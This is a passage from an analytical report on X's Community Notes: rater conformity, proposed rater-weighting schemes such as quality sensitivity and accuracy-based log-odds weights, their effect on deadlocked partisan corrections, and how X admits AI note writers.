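The success rate of notes rose on both kinds of topic, but much less on controversial ones. The researchers compared the two with a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts one group's change from the other's to remove anything that affected both equally. In the first 12 weeks, the success rate rose 8.8 percentage points more on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1). In weeks 13 to 26, the difference was 11.9 points (3.1 to 20.6). When the researchers instead defined a controversial note as one with an extreme viewpoint factor, the success rate for controversial notes fell from 14.3% to 8.0%.

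Minority raters also turned away from contested subjects. Among 1,052 established contributors, the share of minority members' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's, though they rated no fewer notes overall. If a camp's more open-minded members move to safer subjects, notes that correct their own side on divisive subjects could lose the support they most need.

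### How much of this Rating Impact caused

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of Rating Impact from the effects of other changes in the autumn of 2022. Twitter relaxed its criteria for Helpful status at around the same time, which probably explains why notes did better on both kinds of topic. The difference-in-differences estimate removes this effect only if the relaxation helped notes on both kinds equally. Relaxed criteria mostly help notes that had narrowly missed Helpful status, and there may have been more of these on uncontroversial subjects. When Twitter announced Rating Impact, it also promised to admit more contributors at a time and make notes more widely visible. Elon Musk took over the company in late October, and the United States held midterm elections in November.

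The rule's timing is a further problem. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes a later statement from the company that the September requirement had applied only to new contributors and would now apply to everyone. Weatherbed (2022), in *Twitter won't let you write your own Community Notes right away*, reported that extension on 21 December, three days before the study's first 12-week window ended. For nearly all of that window, the established raters whose behaviour changed most could write notes regardless of their score. They might have adjusted early because they expected the extension, but the rater filter had already given them a reason to match final statuses before October.

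The drift towards the middle may also have started earlier. Bertani and colleagues found that contributors' viewpoints were already becoming less sharply divided in the months before October, after Twitter adopted the bridging algorithm. However, the correlation between viewpoint and rating among the 1,202 long-standing contributors was fairly steady until October and then declined.

There is therefore reasonably good evidence that minority raters became less distinct, but only weak evidence that Rating Impact caused this. Twitter said it extended the Rating Impact requirement because average note quality had risen so much.

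### A model of conformity

*Auditing the Auditors* explains the change with a simple model of a rater who wants to be honest but also wants to match the final result. The rater finds both kinds of departure costly, and each cost grows with the square of the distance. The best compromise is a weighted average:

reported rating = *w* × own opinion + (1 − *w*) × expected result

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and a fully honest rater has a *w* of 1. Suppose a rater privately rates a note 0.2 but expects a final result of 0.9. With a *w* of 0.5, the rater reports 0.55, which is close to Somewhat Helpful.

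The researchers prove that if all raters are honest and form opinions as the core model assumes, the estimated note intercepts approach the true ones as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If raters conform, at least one note's estimate stays wrong no matter how much data is added. Conformity also makes moderate members of the minority look like members of the majority, so the minority appears smaller than it is.

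When misinformation is one-sided, the effect on accurate corrections could be good or bad. Raters who expect X to publish a correction of their own side have a reason to mark it Helpful, which could push an accurate note over the threshold. The same raters would help keep the note from being published if they expected it to end up rated Not Helpful.

The model assumes that *w* is lower on more controversial notes, so people conform most on the subjects that divide them. X's rules give some reason to doubt this, because controversial notes often end without a verdict and a rating on such a note doesn't affect the rater's record. A contributor who wants a high score is better off avoiding these notes and rating ones whose outcome is easy to guess. This avoidance would explain the fall in minority ratings on controversial subjects at least as well as conformity does.

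### Rewarding consistency

The same researchers propose to stop rewarding agreement and to weight raters by how consistent they are. Their method, inverse-variance weighting, has two stages. The first fits the core model in the usual way. The second uses the errors from that fit:

1. For each rating, subtract the model's prediction from the actual rating. The difference is the residual.
2. For each rater, take the average of the squared residuals. This is the rater's variance.
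3. Give each rater a weight of 1 divided by the variance.
4. Fit the model again, multiplying each squared error by the rater's weight.

A rater whose ratings typically miss the prediction by 0.2 has a variance of 0.04 and a weight of 25. If the typical miss is 0.4, the variance is 0.16 and the weight is 6.25, so halving the typical error quadruples a rater's weight. The method treats any variance below 0.0001 as 0.0001 to keep a few weights from becoming enormous, but a weight can still reach 10,000.

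Statisticians have long used the same principle to combine measurements from instruments of unequal precision. It suits this use because raters don't lose influence merely by disagreeing with the majority. The prediction already includes each rater's viewpoint, so a minority rater who reliably rates as their viewpoint would suggest has small residuals and keeps full influence.

The researchers tested the method on ratings from mid-2023 to June 2024, using each week's fit to predict the next week's ratings. Its mean absolute error was 5.73% lower than the core model's, and its median absolute error was 27.99% lower. Because the median fell far more than the mean, the method probably improved predictions that were already fairly close and did much less to reduce large errors.

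These gains are in predicting ratings, and a model can get better at that without getting better at picking accurate notes. The researchers prove that their weights give the most precise estimates of any weighting of this kind, but the proof assumes that everyone rates honestly, so it doesn't cover the conformity that motivated the proposal. The researchers also leave open whether the new weights would change how people behave.

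### Rewarding responsiveness to quality

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes a different measure of a rater's worth, based on how strongly their ratings respond to the note intercept. The paper calls this intercept the note's "quality", though it is not the same as accuracy.

Their model adds one number per rater, the quality sensitivity:

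predicted rating = global mean + rater generosity + (quality sensitivity × note intercept) + (rater viewpoint factor × note viewpoint factor)

X's core model is the special case in which every rater has a sensitivity of 1. A rater with a sensitivity of 0 doesn't respond to quality at all, and one with a sensitivity of 1.5 responds to it 50% more strongly than the core model assumes. Sensitivity can't be negative.

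The method begins by removing the global mean, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint term from each rating. What remains is the adjusted rating. With the viewpoint factors held fixed, the core model counts all adjusted ratings equally towards the note intercept, while the new method weights them:

note intercept = sum of (sensitivity × adjusted rating) / (sum of sensitivity² + penalty)

It then estimates each rater's sensitivity from all the notes that person has rated:

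sensitivity = (sum of (adjusted rating × note intercept) + penalty) / (sum of note intercept² + penalty)

The top line is large when a rater's adjusted ratings are high on notes with high intercepts and low on notes with low ones. The penalty pulls every rater's sensitivity towards 1, so a newcomer starts with ordinary influence and loses it only after a run of uninformative ratings. Each formula depends on the other's result, so the method fits everything else with the sensitivities fixed, then updates the sensitivities, and repeats this for five rounds.

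Goyal and colleagues connect this to peer prediction, a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 2005 that scoring each person's report against other people's reports can make honest reporting the best strategy. The sensitivity estimate similarly compares a rater's ratings with the verdict from everyone's ratings after removing the effect of viewpoint. X already uses a related idea in its check for unexpected "Incorrect" ratings.

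### Tests on election-year ratings

Goyal and colleagues fitted their model to 45 million ratings that 412,381 people gave to 365,431 notes in the six months before the 2024 US election. They first checked that sensitivity is a real trait and not noise by splitting each person's ratings at random into two halves and estimating sensitivity in each half with a simpler method. The two estimates correlated at 0.41 across all raters and at 0.89 among those with at least 500 ratings. Adjusting for viewpoint hardly changed the overall figure.

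Most raters' influence would change modestly. The median rater would count 1.01 times as much as in the core model, the lowest 1% at most 0.48 times as much, and the highest 1% at least 1.45 times as much. Neither side of the viewpoint line would lose much influence, since the average sensitivities were 0.98 on one side and 1.01 on the other.

The main practical benefit is speed. The researchers studied notes that first appeared in October 2024 and eventually had at least 200 ratings. They estimated each note's intercept from a small random sample of its ratings and compared it with the later estimate based on nearly all of them. They then calculated how many ratings the new method needed to match the core model's accuracy.

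| Ratings used by the core model | Saving with quality sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 20 | 27% |
| 40 | 26% |
| 80 | 30% |
| 160 | 40% |

The new method would need about 15 ratings where the core model needs 20, which could help when notes get too few ratings. However, the test covered only notes that eventually attracted plenty of ratings. The researchers also point out that they compared each model with its own later estimate, so a model that quickly settled on the wrong answer would still score well.

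To test the method on notes of known quality, they built a synthetic dataset that kept the real pattern of who rated what. They made some of the raters "bad": these raters followed only their viewpoint, rated at random or always gave the same answer. With 30% bad raters, the new method's squared error in estimating note quality was 0.143, against 0.194 for the core model. With 50%, it was 0.204 against 0.324. With no bad raters, the new method was still slightly better, at 0.101 against 0.107. Sensitivity separated bad raters from good ones with a score of 0.95 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance.

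These results show that the method works when raters behave as its formula assumes. The simulation also gave notes on both sides the same range of quality. When misinformation is one-sided, accurate corrections cluster on one side of the line, which makes quality and viewpoint harder to separate.

In another test, the researchers added coordinated attacks to the real data. They formed 100 groups of up to 80 experienced raters, each drawn from one side, and had them mark well-regarded notes from the other side Not Helpful. The attacks moved the targeted notes' scores under both methods, but the average squared change was 8 to 39% smaller with quality sensitivity. The attacks resemble partisan resistance to corrections, except that the targeted notes had already won broad approval, with at least 200 ratings and some of the highest intercepts on their side. An accurate note that one side rejects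 from the start never gets that approval.

### A predictable partisan and a careful rater

Goyal and colleagues considered and rejected inverse-variance weighting before choosing their own method, because it gives predictable raters more weight whether or not they rate well. Someone who always votes with their side has small residuals, since the viewpoint term explains nearly all their ratings. So does someone who marks every note Helpful, since the rater generosity term explains that. Moderates, and people whose politics don't fit on a single line, are harder to predict and so lose influence.

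When they calculated such weights from their 2024 data, the weights rose sharply with the strength of a rater's viewpoint, even after they adjusted for how unpredictable each note was. *Auditing the Auditors* doesn't include that adjustment, so this isn't an exact test of its proposal, but both versions reward small residuals.

For example, suppose two people each rate the same 20 notes. Half the notes are good, with an intercept of 0.2, and half are bad, with an intercept of −0.2. Each side of the viewpoint line has as many good notes as bad ones, and the notes have a viewpoint factor of 0.5 on one side and −0.5 on the other. The global mean is 0.5, and neither rater is unusually generous.

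The partisan has a viewpoint factor of 1 and marks every note from one side Helpful and every note from the other Not Helpful. The core model predicts these ratings except for the part due to quality, so every residual is 0.2 in size and their variance is 0.04.

The careful rater has a viewpoint factor of 0, judges each note on its merits, and is right 80% of the time. The model predicts 0.7 for a good note and 0.3 for a bad one, but actual ratings are either 1 or 0. The residual is 0.3 in size when the rater is right and 0.7 when the rater is wrong, so the variance is 0.17.

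| | Partisan | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Inverse-variance weight | 25 | 5.9 |
| Quality sensitivity after 20 ratings | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| Quality sensitivity after 200 similar ratings | 0.21 | 1.39 |

Inverse-variance weighting gives the partisan more than four times the careful rater's influence, even though the partisan's ratings contain no information about quality. Weighting by quality sensitivity gives the careful rater more influence, and the gap grows with experience. Without the penalty that Goyal and colleagues chose, the sensitivities in the table would be 0 and 1.5.

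Inverse-variance weighting wouldn't always favor the partisan over the careful rater. If the intercepts were further from zero, the partisan's indifference to quality would produce larger residuals, and the careful rater would become easier to predict. The weighting favors the partisan mainly when viewpoint explains much more of the ratings than quality does, as on divisive political subjects.

The weakness is especially serious when misinformation is one-sided. A correction of one side's false claim needs support from people on that side who sometimes vote against their own side. This inconsistency makes their votes hard to predict, so inverse-variance weighting would reduce their influence.

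A group could abuse quality sensitivity by rating honestly for months to build up influence and then using that influence against a few chosen notes, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. Quality sensitivity also keeps some of the pressure to conform, since a rater gains influence by agreeing with the verdict that other people's ratings produce. Goyal and colleagues reply that the viewpoint term accounts for political disagreement, so raters lose influence only for disagreeing in ways that their politics doesn't explain.

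### What the weights do for a deadlocked note

Suppose an accurate note corrects a false claim that favours side B. Of its raters, 35% are partisans of side A, 35% are partisans of side B, and 30% are careful raters like the one above. The claim is easy to check, so all the careful raters mark the note Helpful. Side A's partisans also all mark it Helpful, and side B's partisans all mark it Not Helpful, so 65% of the ratings are Helpful.

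The table shows the note's intercept under each method, without the penalties on notes. It uses the sensitivities after 20 ratings, rescaled as in Goyal and colleagues' work so that the average rater has a sensitivity of 1. The last column shows the intercept of a note that everyone marks Helpful.

| Method | Deadlocked accurate note | Note that everyone likes |
|---|---|---|
| Core model | 0.15 | 0.50 |
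| Inverse-variance weighting | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Quality sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.48 |

No method brings the deadlocked note near the threshold of 0.40. Inverse-variance weighting makes its position worse, because the two sets of partisans cancel each other out and the careful raters who could break the tie get less weight. Quality sensitivity helps a little. Longer records or a weaker penalty would spread the sensitivities further apart and bring the note's score closer to that of the note everyone likes, but X would then need to set a new threshold.

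Even this small gain depends on the generous assumption that the raters with high sensitivity are also the ones who recognise accurate corrections of partisan claims. The method can hardly test this. It estimates sensitivity by multiplying each adjusted rating by the note's intercept, and a deadlocked note has a low intercept, so ratings on such notes barely affect the estimate. In the example, side B's partisans vote just as their viewpoint predicts, so their adjusted ratings are zero and blocking the note barely lowers their estimated sensitivity.

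A person's sensitivity therefore depends mostly on how they rate notes with clear results, such as those on scams and fake images. Someone could rate these notes carefully, earn above-average influence, and then reject every accurate correction of their own party. Weighting by quality sensitivity would give this person more power to block corrections than the core model does. Goyal and colleagues show that people who respond to quality in one random half of their ratings also do so in the other half, but don't test whether people who are careful about scams are also careful about elections.

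They do discuss a similar case, in which an expert notices a flaw that most raters miss. The expert gains influence if later ratings move the note's estimated quality towards the expert's view as the facts spread. In the Los Angeles case, the facts were public from the start, but the accurate notes were still unpublished a week later. The raters who had supported those notes were right, but their records could not show it because the only standard was other people's ratings, not the county's count.

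## Weighting raters by agreement with later-verified outcomes

A platform could score each rater on past notes whose claims were later settled by evidence from outside the ratings, such as the county's vote count, and give raters with better scores more influence over new notes. Anyone who had marked an accurate note about Pratt's votes Helpful would gain influence, even though X had not published the note.

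In its simplest form, the score is:

rater accuracy = correct ratings on settled notes / all ratings on settled notes

A rating is correct if it is Helpful and the evidence supports the note, or Not Helpful and the evidence contradicts it. Ratings made after the outcome became known can't count, because raters could copy the answer. The score also has to depend on whether the note's claim is true, not the post's, since both can be true. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of published notes on posts that Grok had judged true addressed framing, context, outdated information or minor details without disputing the post's main claim.

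No platform is known to weight note raters this way. The closest precedent is Facebook's handling of users who reported news stories as false. In 2018, The Washington Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news* described a trustworthiness score between zero and one. Facebook denied having a central reputation score. But its product manager Tessa Lyons, quoted in MarTech's *Facebook to WaPo*, said that if a fact-checker had confirmed someone's earlier report, Facebook might give that person's later reports more weight than those of someone who reported articles indiscriminately. These reports only helped choose stories for review. According to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), independent fact-checkers then decided whether a story was false.

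### The log-odds rule

A classical result in decision theory gives the best weight for each person in a group choosing between two options. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state it for a person who is right with probability *p*:

weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The weight is the logarithm of the odds that the person is right. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and someone who is right 90% of the time calls it true. The odds are now 9 to 1 that it is true. Two other people, each right 70% of the time, call it false. Their odds multiply to about 5.4 to 1 that it is false, so the claim still has about a 62% chance of being true. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum of weighted votes.

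| Rater's accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |

Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. A weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because the two best members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

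The rule assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand, that everyone's accuracy is known, and that people make errors independently. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, consider only independence truly restrictive, since data can show how often each answer is right. Political raters are unlikely to be independent. If 100 partisans all take their view from one commentator, the rule counts that one opinion 100 times. In the model in *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions*, even modest correlation could make the majority view of a group's early deciders less accurate than the view of one member chosen at random.

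A platform would also have to estimate accuracy from short records. Berend and Kontorovich point out that someone who has been right every time so far would get an infinite weight. They analyse a cautious alternative that sets each person's weight to their measured accuracy minus one half. This works with as little as one settled item per person, but it can't take full advantage of a single outstanding rater. Some raters will also look accurate by luck. Of 1,000 people who guess on 20 settled notes, about 21 will get at least 15 right and appear to be at least 75% accurate.

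Anyone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their Not Helpful rating becomes a reason to publish. This makes mathematical sense, and it helped when *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) simulated news spreading among 4,039 users on a real Facebook friendship network. Some users flagged stories correctly 90% of the time, some 50% and some 10%. In each of 100 rounds, 25 new stories appeared, and the algorithm chose five stories for an expert to check. It used the expert's verdicts to estimate each user's error rates for true and false stories separately.

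The algorithm performed nearly as well as a version that knew every user's real accuracy. It stayed effective even when most users were hostile, while a method that trusted everyone equally got worse. But the expert was always right, and the hostile users were wrong about everything, which made the hostile users easy to detect. A partisan who is careful about scams but unreliable about elections would be much harder to detect.

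### When one side has the better record

Suppose each side has 100 raters, and raters are right 75% of the time on side A and 55% of the time on side B. Side A's weights add up to 110 and side B's to 20, so side A has about 85% of the total weight. If the platform counts weighted votes, 60 raters from side A can outvote the other 40 and all 100 raters from side B combined.

Requiring a large majority doesn't fully restore side B's influence. In the earlier two-camp example, a note with unanimous support from one camp needed an average rating of 0.80 from the other to reach the required 0.90 overall. With these weights, it would need an average of only about 0.35 from side B. X could still say that people on both sides had taken part, but the note wouldn't need broad approval from side B.

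Part of the gap in accuracy could also come from partisan rating rather than better judgment. Suppose there are 100 settled notes, all accurate, with 70 correcting side B and 30 correcting side A. A rater on side A who approves every correction of side B and rejects every correction of side A scores 70%. A rater on side B who does the reverse scores 30%. Neither considered the evidence, and their scores differ only because more of the misinformation came from side B.

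A fairer score would measure accuracy separately on notes about each side's posts and average the two. A loyalist on either side would then score 50% and have no weight. The settled notes would also need to include plenty of inaccurate ones, or a rater who marked every note Helpful would score 100%.

### Weighting within each side

The platform could instead give each side half the total weight and use accuracy only to divide that half among its members. Suppose side B has 20 raters with an accuracy of 0.8 and 80 with 0.5. The 80 have a log-odds weight of zero, so the 20 receive all of side B's half. If their errors are independent, a majority of the 20 will be right more than 99% of the time, compared with about 87% for an unweighted majority of all 100.

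The table applies this to an accurate note that corrects side B. All 100 raters on side A, each with an accuracy of 0.75, mark it Helpful, and side B's 80 less accurate raters all mark it Not Helpful. The score is the weighted average rating minus a baseline of 0.5, and the publication threshold is 0.40.

| Weights | Side B's share of the weight | Score if 16 of side B's 20 best raters mark it Helpful | Score if none of them do |
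|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| By accuracy across everyone | 20% | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| By accuracy within each side | 50% | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Within-side weighting is barely enough to keep the note, and only because side B's most accurate raters support it. If they reject it too, the note scores no better than with equal weights.

X's core model already does part of this. It estimates each camp's opinion separately, which is why the intercept stayed the same in the earlier example when one camp had 90 raters and the other had 10. Giving one camp more weight has the same effect as giving it more raters. Accuracy weights inside the core model would therefore mainly change which raters most influence the estimate of each camp's opinion, provided that raters' viewpoint factors stayed fixed and the penalties were small.

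Shapley and Grofman suggest a similar method for cases where members of a bloc make related errors, which is to find the best rule within each bloc and then treat the bloc as a single voter. But they would also weight the blocs by accuracy, so with only two blocs, the more accurate one would win every disagreement. Giving both sides equal weight gives up some expected accuracy to keep the requirement that they agree.

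This weighting also concentrates power in side B's trusted accounts, so attackers would need to control only a few of them. Laprevotte cites research showing that strategically placed accounts can already manipulate bridging by faking agreement across party lines. Side B's most accurate raters might also be its most moderate, in which case their agreement with side A would be weaker evidence of consensus.

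### How well ordinary people judge accuracy

Crowds can judge accuracy well without any weighting by past accuracy. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared crowd and fact-checker ratings of 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans rated articles from only the headline and opening. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups matched the fact-checkers' average about as closely as the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another.

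Later research supports this result but shows its limits. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues cite their own 2024 review of crowd studies as strong evidence that people can identify misinformation when researchers give them a set of posts to judge. Volunteers on Community Notes, however, choose what to judge, and they tend to flag posts from the other party and favor fact-checks from their own.

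Most evidence for weighting people by past accuracy comes from nonpolitical topics. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* describes using people's scores on training images to keep only the best performers, weight everyone by performance, or do both. It cites studies in which smaller, more skilled crowds did better in some fields, though it is unclear how many people to keep. No comparable trial has tested whether such weights help people agree on political corrections.

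### What strong partisans contribute

Martel and colleagues tested whether strong partisans judge headlines less well than other people, which bears on whether a platform should give them less weight for being partisan. In late 2022, they showed 2,380 Americans 80 headlines and asked them to flag false or misleading ones and explain why. They measured political motivation by combining hostility to the other party, extreme positions on issues and political knowledge.

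The more motivated half of participants wrote 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines, while the less motivated half wrote 5,305, 61.5% of them on false headlines. The more motivated participants were more biased against the other party's headlines but also better at telling true from false. The results were similar when the researchers analysed each of the three measures separately, which suggests that political knowledge alone does not explain them.

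Participants were also fairly willing to flag falsehoods that suited their own side. Compared with false headlines that suited the other side, the odds of flagging were only about 21% lower for false headlines that suited their own side, but 79% lower for true headlines that suited the other side.

The researchers then studied notes from the first half of 2021, when Community Notes was a small pilot. Two professional fact-checkers assessed 461 of the tweets that contributors had called misleading. The more politically extreme half of contributors wrote about twice as many notes on these tweets as the less extreme half, and the fact-checkers agreed with each group about 79% of the time. Excluding the more extreme half would have removed about two-thirds of the correct notes.

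This is a good reason to weight raters by their record instead of by how moderate they are, but it is weaker evidence that partisans would approve corrections of their own side. In the pilot, 67.1% of notes were about false tweets that favored the other party, and only 11.8% were about false tweets that favored the note writer's own party. Both studies measured what people flagged, not how they rated other people's notes.

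Martel and colleagues also found that Republicans in the pilot agreed with the fact-checkers less often than Democrats did, and that Republican-leaning participants in the survey flagged more true headlines. If fact-checkers set the standard, weighting all raters together would probably reduce Republicans' influence, and Republicans could reasonably ask who chose the fact-checkers.

### Which claims get settled, and who settles them

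Fact-checkers reach only a small share of claims. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* (2023) counted 976 fact-checks by local American outlets between January and Election Day 2022. These fact-checks covered more than 1,300 claims, while thousands more went unchecked. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) reports that the number of active fact-checking projects worldwide has fallen from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437.

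Fact-checkers' choice of claims can distort raters' scores even if every verdict is right. If fact-checkers mostly check one party's claims, loyal members of the other party will look accurate, as in the example with 70 and 30 notes. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) report long-standing criticism that fact-checkers choose claims subjectively and evaluate them inconsistently. Earlier studies disagree about how serious the inconsistency is, though one found that different fact-checkers gave consistent verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections.

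Some critics object to the power that verdicts give fact-checkers. An article in the magazine Reason complained that Facebook chose the fact-checkers, automatically showed posts they rated false to fewer people, and let them handle appeals against their own decisions. People who shared this distrust liked Community Notes because no central authority decided what was true. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) considers crowd judgments more legitimate by democratic standards than centralised fact-checking, but also suggests using known answers to calibrate them. Outcome-based weights would also calibrate crowd judgments this way, and would bring back some of the central authority that bridging avoids.

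Official records could reduce the problem, since nobody needs a fact-checker to look up a vote count. The claim about Pratt concerned what the county had reported, so the county's published results could settle it even for someone who suspected fraud. They couldn't settle the broader claim that the election was stolen, because someone who thinks the officials are corrupt wouldn't accept them as proof. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* argues that people who distrust every referee can take agreement among sources as a sign of a deeper plot.

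Weighting raters by verified outcomes would not work if the crowd decided the outcomes. A commenter on *How to resolve forecasts with no central authority* suggests using the Community Notes algorithm to settle disputed predictions. If a platform scored raters this way, deadlocked claims would never be settled, and raters would again gain influence by agreeing with one another.

### Whether a record carries over to new claims

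The proposal assumes that people who were right about settled claims will be right about new ones, which may not hold. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a study of fake accounts on LinkedIn in which only a few users remained accurate at reporting them over time. Settled claims are also likely to be the easier ones, so accuracy on them may be a poor predictor of accuracy on harder claims.

A platform could score people only on political claims, or only on claims that favour their own side, but most raters would then have very few settled notes. Predictions would provide more outcomes to score. Sempere (2023) proposes in *Incorporate keeping track of accuracy into X (previously Twitter)* that X let users record predictions, settle them later and keep a tally of who was right. But someone who forecasts Tesla's share price well may not be good at judging a note about ballots.

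Weighting raters this way could work even when verification is slow, because the weights would come from earlier cases and be ready when a new rumour started. During the 2022 midterms, the median fact-check came four days after the false narrative appeared, according to research that Laprevotte cites. That is too late for most viral posts, but such delays would mainly affect how quickly a platform learned about new raters or noticed that an experienced one had become unreliable.

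It is less clear that raters would accept the weights. Goyal and colleagues defend unequal influence by comparing rating not to voting but to gathering information, where accurate people normally get more weight. This defence works better for estimating whether a claim is true than for deciding whether two political camps have agreed. Within-side weighting at least gives both camps equal influence, but side B's other 80 raters could still object that 20 people had spoken for them.

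### The effect on the Los Angeles notes

X could have applied either version from the first hours of the Los Angeles rumour, using weights based on earlier elections. If liberal raters had the better records, weighting across everyone might well have led X to publish one of the 51 accurate notes, and would have helped to keep the eight false notes hidden. With the accuracies of 0.75 and 0.55 used above, a note with unanimous liberal support would have needed about 35% approval from conservatives to be published. Conservatives could then fairly have said that liberals had decided the matter.

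With within-side weighting, the notes would have needed about 80% approval from conservative raters, counted by weight. The result would have depended on the conservatives with the best records, and the "No Consensus" label doesn't show how they voted. The change would have helped if they accepted the notes but were outnumbered, and made no difference if they rejected the notes like the rest of their side.

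Researchers could check this with X's public data. They could score raters on claims from earlier elections that official records had settled, then see how the most accurate conservatives rated the 51 notes. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The case would also have improved the weights for the next rumour. The US attorney's statement came on 6 June, according to Democracy Docket's *L.A. mayoral race voter fraud claim gets debunked* (2026), so a platform that accepted it could have updated raters' scores within days. *Los Angeles mayoral candidate Nithya Raman didn't concede the race* (Briceño, 2026) reported that the county had until 3 July to submit its results. A platform that waited for those results could have updated the scores only after X had locked the status of most notes about the rumour, but still four months before the November midterms.

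## Notes written by experts and AI systems

A platform could leave the scoring rule alone and give raters better notes to judge. Unlike changing the weights, this wouldn't reduce any rater's influence, and a note would still need approval from people who usually disagree.

How much expert and AI writers can help depends on why a note has not appeared. If the note is weak, better research and writing can improve it. They can also ease a shortage of ratings, because raters who agree on a good note quickly have more time for others. Their effect on a deadlock is harder to predict. If side B's raters reject a correction because it sounds hostile or cites a source they distrust, a better draft might win them over. If they object to the correction itself, they may accept only a draft that leaves it out.

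### Fact-checkers as sources

Professional fact-checkers influence Community Notes through contributors who cite their articles. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) examined this dependence. A fact-checking article goes through several rounds of editing and may address a broader claim than a particular post makes, while a note usually rebuts a single post. A contributor who cites a fact-check is therefore often applying a general finding to a specific case. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarises one of the 2025 study's results, that notes were about twice as likely to cite fact-checkers when they addressed previously documented misinformation.

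The supply of fact-checks varies greatly by language. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) collected notes from September 2024 to June 2025 and looked for links to organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. Fifty-nine of these organisations publish mainly in English, while 24 languages have only one each. Counting links misses contributors who read a fact-check but cite the original document it led them to.

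It is hard to tell whether citing a fact-checker helps a note succeed, because fact-checkers tend to pick prominent claims that they can check, and notes on such claims might do well without the citation. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) found no clear relationship between a link to Snopes, a fact-checking site, and a note's ratings, but only about 70 of the notes it studied had one. Waiting for a fact-check can also delay a note. Miller and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which crowds were faster than professionals, though on common misinformation topics the crowds tended to build on professional work.

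### Fact-checkers as writers

In Meta's former programme in the United States, fact-checkers' verdicts took effect without approval from raters. On X, a fact-checker's note needs the same approval from raters as anyone else's.

X gives some privileges to "top writers", whose notes get priority when it notifies contributors about notes to rate. To qualify, writers need at least ten more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones, and this surplus must be at least 4% of all the notes they have written. Only 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 qualified. A fact-checking organisation could also qualify, but if it wrote mainly about disputed political claims, many of its notes would deadlock and it might fall short.

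*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that notes should complement, not replace, professional fact-checking. One reason is ethical, since volunteers do unpaid research for profit-making companies and see violent material without the training and support that professionals get. The paper also warns that cutting funding for fact-checking organisations reduces their ability to work, which would hurt notes too because contributors would have fewer fact-checks to cite.

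Some experts now contribute by building AI systems that write notes. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes one that covers only US politicians, federal policy and election integrity, and publishes every step it takes.

### How X admits AI writers

X admitted the first writer to its AI Note Writer interface in September 2025. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, describe how it works:

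1. A developer registers an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and is not already a contributor.
2. The AI writer drafts notes in a test mode, and X checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
3. Another classifier, ClaimOpinion, scores how well each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. X trained it on raters' past tags and the final status of notes. At least 30% of the test notes must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.
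4. Once admitted, the writer receives posts from feeds based on users' requests for notes, and can submit notes up to a daily limit.
5. Contributors see a label saying that AI wrote the note, and rate it like any other. The usual scoring algorithm decides whether it appears.

Of the 65 accounts that began the test, 32 submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active. Only five failed on ClaimOpinion. Most of the others either never finished the 50 drafts or passed and then submitted nothing.

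The admission tests don't check whether a note is true. X leaves that to raters, but an unpublished note can still do harm. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote a false note about the "No Kings" protests, and that a screenshot of the note spread before raters had finished judging it.

The feeds differ in how much evidence of demand X requires before adding a post. New writers have access only to the smallest.

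| Feed | What puts a post in it | Posts per day | Median age of post on arrival | Share of posts with a published human note that it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests for a note | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests, with a lower bar | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | Other signs of doubt, such as asking Grok if the post is true | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

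A writer limited to the Small feed usually sees a post when it is already ten hours old, which is late for a fast-spreading rumour.

### How quotas discourage difficult notes

X sets each writer's daily limit according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

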